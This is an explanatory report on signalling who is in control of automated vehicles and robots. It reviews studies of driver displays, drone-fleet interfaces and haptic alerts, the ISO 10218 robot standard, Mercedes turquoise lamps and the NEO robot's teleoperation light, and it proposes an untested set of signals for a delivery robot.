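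Drivers disagreed widely about who was in control, and the cruise control and lane-keeping graphics made no significant difference to their answers. More than 30% thought the car was fully in control of speed and distance, while more than 8% thought the driver was. For steering, about 16% chose the car, more than 18% chose the driver, and most of the rest said control was shared in some way.

The hands-on-wheel message helped. With no message, 82.5% of drivers knew that they had to hold the wheel, compared with 87.8% with the icon and about 94% with the icon and text. The icon and text together cut wrong and "don't know" answers by about two-thirds and made drivers more likely to say that they were doing the steering.

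The study supports putting the driver's duty in words and keeping those words on the screen all the time. Many cars show such a message only after the driver has let go of the wheel. The results do not prove that graphics are useless. Every picture contained the same two standard icons for the active functions, and none showed the automation switched off, so the study could not test whether drivers can tell one mode from another. The researchers had also explained Level 2 to everyone just before the questions, including the rule about hands. Answers about speed may have varied partly because of the question itself, since cruise control controls the speed but the driver has to supervise it.

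*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows one operator a miniature 3D model of a site through a mixed-reality headset, with a fleet of drones moving around it. When the operator takes manual control of a drone, it turns yellow on the model and on a flat map, and the word "Manual" appears on a status board and a control panel. The operator can fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others carry on by themselves. An early version swung the whole view round to the selected drone, but pilots said they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced this with a gentler zoom.

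Six experienced drone pilots used the interface for simulated seven-minute building inspections. The researchers paused each run three times, hid the interface and asked the pilots about the state of the mission and the drones.

| Fleet size | Score on drone status (0 to 1) | Score on mission progress (0 to 1) | Pilots' workload rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
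| 10 drones | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 15 drones | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 |

The scores measure general awareness. Manual control appeared in the questions only as one of four reasons why a drone might have stopped working automatically, and the pilots were unlikely to forget which drone they were flying themselves. Xu and colleagues report that the interface made changes between control modes clearer, but they did not compare it with another interface. Its consistent colours and labels are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether they make those changes clearer. The fall in the drone-status score is a warning for any remote operations centre, though it comes from only six people.

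Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) also studied general awareness, in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen people at Cranfield University monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles closed in. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side the hazard was coming from, or both. For the drone, their overall awareness rating averaged 16.0 with the cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the cameras were on. Workload did not change significantly, although the study was too small to rule out a modest rise.

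Participants in this experiment could not steer, so they could not be mistaken about who had control. They also rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. People with blank screens and a vibrating vest rated themselves more aware than people watching four camera views, but their ratings aren't enough to establish whether they were. The result is a reason to try communicating by touch when an operator's eyes are busy, but it doesn't directly support any particular way of signalling who is in control.

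### Industrial robots

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot itself and one for the robot installed in a workplace. ISO revised both in February 2025. ISO (2025) lists "mode requirements" among the main changes to the first part and classes single-point-of-control as a safety function, alongside speed limits and the interlock that prevents an unexpected restart. Single-point-of-control means only one station at a time can set the robot moving.

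According to ISO (2025), the second part has clauses on modes, status indication, single-point-of-control, and local and remote control, and it lists remote interventions among the topics for the instruction handbook. IDEC, an industrial-controls supplier, lists a clause on local, remote and single-point control as an addition to this part. Such provisions guard against arrangements like the *McCain*'s backup manual mode, in which any station could take the steering from any other.

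The standard also governs how people choose a mode. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards institute ANSI, describes a selector that people can lock in each position, such as a key switch. Each position must be clearly identifiable and allow only one control or operating mode. An access code can replace the key.

A key switch of this kind is a good signal as long as its position alone decides the mode, because the same switch then both sets the mode and shows it. If software or a remote station can also change the mode, the switch is no longer reliable, because the key stays where the last person left it. A robot with remote control also needs a status light driven by the arbiter.

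The second part of the standard excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, and the movement of robots on mobile platforms. Makers of delivery robots and home robots therefore have to look elsewhere for a rule on showing who is in control, or invent their own.

### Turquoise lamps and blue ears

Mercedes-Benz has fitted outside lamps that show when Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, is driving. The lamps are in the front and rear lights and the mirror indicators, and stay turquoise while the system is active, according to Mercedes-Benz. They show other road users that the car is driving itself, and let police tell whether the driver is allowed to do something else. According to Electrek, existing vehicle lights, traffic lights and emergency lights do not use turquoise.

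Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced permits for the turquoise lamps in two US states. California's permit covered test cars, at first for two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. At the time, the company told AutoVision News that the United States, China and the UN body for vehicle rules had no general framework for them. China has since proposed requiring a blue-green lamp on Level 3 cars.

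A dark lamp can mean either manual driving or Level 2. A police officer does not need to tell these apart, because the driver has to watch the road in both cases. The lamp does not help the driver, who cannot see most of it from the seat.

People at home may care less about which software is running than about whether a stranger is operating the robot. Fortune (2025) reports that when NEO, a humanoid household robot from 1X, faces complicated chores, an employee in a virtual-reality headset operates its body and sees through its cameras. In a trial with a newspaper reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that remote operation happens only on request, that owners schedule tasks in an app and can end them at any time, and that NEO's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over.

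On this description, the light shows that an operator has permission to take over, which is slightly different from showing who is in control. For privacy, permission is more useful to show, because an operator who may take over may also be looking. But someone about to hand NEO a hot pan needs to know whether a person or the software is moving the arm at that moment, and one blue light can't show both.

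The two colours also have conflicting meanings. Blue ears on a NEO mean a person may be operating it, while a turquoise lamp on a Mercedes means no person is driving. A child who has learned the first signal could easily misread the second, and in poor light many adults would struggle to tell the colours apart.

### A worked set of signals

The following table lists signals for the delivery robot described in the previous section. Nobody has tested this set, and a maker would need to try it on operators and passers-by before relying on it.

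| State | Light on the robot | Sound | Effect on the operator's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner drives | Steady turquoise | None | Joystick is stiff and has no effect |
| Planner drives and asks for help | Steady turquoise | Repeating two-note tone at the operator's desk | Joystick vibrates but has no effect; the screen counts down to the fallback |
| Operator drives | White band that moves round the robot | Robot announces "remote operator driving" once | Joystick loosens and works; the screen shows "You have control. Robot will still brake" |
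| Operator drives and reflex controller brakes | Moving white band and red brake lights | Short, sharp tone at the desk | Joystick pushes back against forward movement; the screen marks the obstacle |
| Robot refuses a request for control | No change | One low note at the desk | Joystick stays stiff; the screen gives the reason and when to try again |
| Contact lost, robot pulls over | Slowly flashing turquoise | Robot announces "pulling over" | Joystick stiffens; the screen shows "No contact"; the robot rejects late commands |
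| Robot has stopped and nobody has control | Steady amber | Quiet chime every 30 seconds | Operator must centre the joystick and accept control before it works |
| Arbiter has a fault | Flashing red | Continuous alarm | Brakes hold the robot and no station can move it |

Suppose the robot reaches a strip of roped-off pavement. It slows down and requests help. It shows passers-by nothing new, because they don't need to do anything. The operator's joystick vibrates, and the screen shows that the robot will pull over in 20 seconds. When the operator accepts, the joystick loosens and the white band starts to move. If a dog runs out, the robot brakes and the joystick pushes back, so the operator can tell at once that the robot is braking and has not broken down.

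The most important signal is the one in the joystick, because the operator is holding it when acting on a mistaken belief about who is in control. Requiring the operator to centre the joystick before taking over also prevents a lever mismatch like the one at Nogales.

Some states look the same to some people. An engineer can check whether this is acceptable by asking whether everybody who sees the same signal should do the same thing. "Planner drives" and "planner asks for help" can look identical from the pavement because a pedestrian should treat the robot the same way in both. They should look different at the operator's desk, where the controls behave differently in each state. Every state lights a lamp, so a robot with no lamp lit is either switched off or has a broken lamp, and nobody should mistake it for one that is driving itself normally.

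The braking row departs from the advice of Jalaeian and colleagues, who argue that people must always be able to take full control. They cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people. Their argument is weaker for a slow robot whose reflex controller can only brake, because stopping on a pavement seldom does harm. It would be much stronger if the controller could also steer or speed up. Even a brake can trap a robot on a level crossing, so it would be reasonable to add a deliberate, clearly labelled override that lasts a few seconds.

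### Missed alerts, unlearned codes and false trust

People miss signals. Pilots overlook changes on the mode annunciator, and drivers in one road study did not notice that the car's automation had switched off, despite a sound accompanying the change. Adding signals can make this worse. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that signals mask one another in crowded settings and that a misleading interruption can degrade a person's decisions. One FleetScape pilot described repeatedly running through a mental checklist to keep up with a large fleet.

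This objection is correct, so no transfer of control should depend on somebody noticing a light or a tone. That is why the robot in the table keeps driving, or pulls over, until the operator accepts control. A signal built into the controls, such as a stiff joystick, is harder to miss than one on a screen because the operator feels it when trying to act. An operator who never touches the joystick won't feel it, though, and only the countdown and the fallback cover that case.

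Codes are a problem because most people never learn them. In the Delft study, the icon alone did worse than the icon with plain words, and even with the words, about 6% of drivers answered wrongly or were unsure. Pedestrians get no briefing. It is best to use few codes and put words or speech beside them, as the table does with its announcements. Industry-wide agreement on colours would also help, but it has to come before more makers follow 1X and Mercedes-Benz in choosing their own. Passers-by don't need a code if the robot visibly slows down for them.

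False trust is the hardest of the three. A turquoise light may suggest that a robot has seen the person in front of it, when it shows only that the planner is in charge. The Delft study found that no single display element changed drivers' trust in the car. But the drivers answered questions about a picture for only a few minutes, and people who live with a lamp for a year may react differently. A signal can also make people feel better informed, as in the Cranfield ratings, whether or not they are.

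Designers can reduce this risk by using the light only to show who has control and showing separately what the robot has detected. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend displays that let people see when a machine has misread its surroundings, even if the machine has not detected the error. For example, an operator's screen can outline every detected obstacle on the camera view. If a child appears without an outline, the operator can see that the robot has missed the child and stop the robot.

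An unlit light can also mislead. If a household robot's blue light is off, its owner will assume that nobody is watching. BGR notes that sceptics worry about hacking, and an intruder who controlled the robot's software could probably switch the light off. A camera light wired to the camera's power supply is harder to defeat, and a physical switch that cuts the robot's radio lets the owner end remote control without relying on a light.
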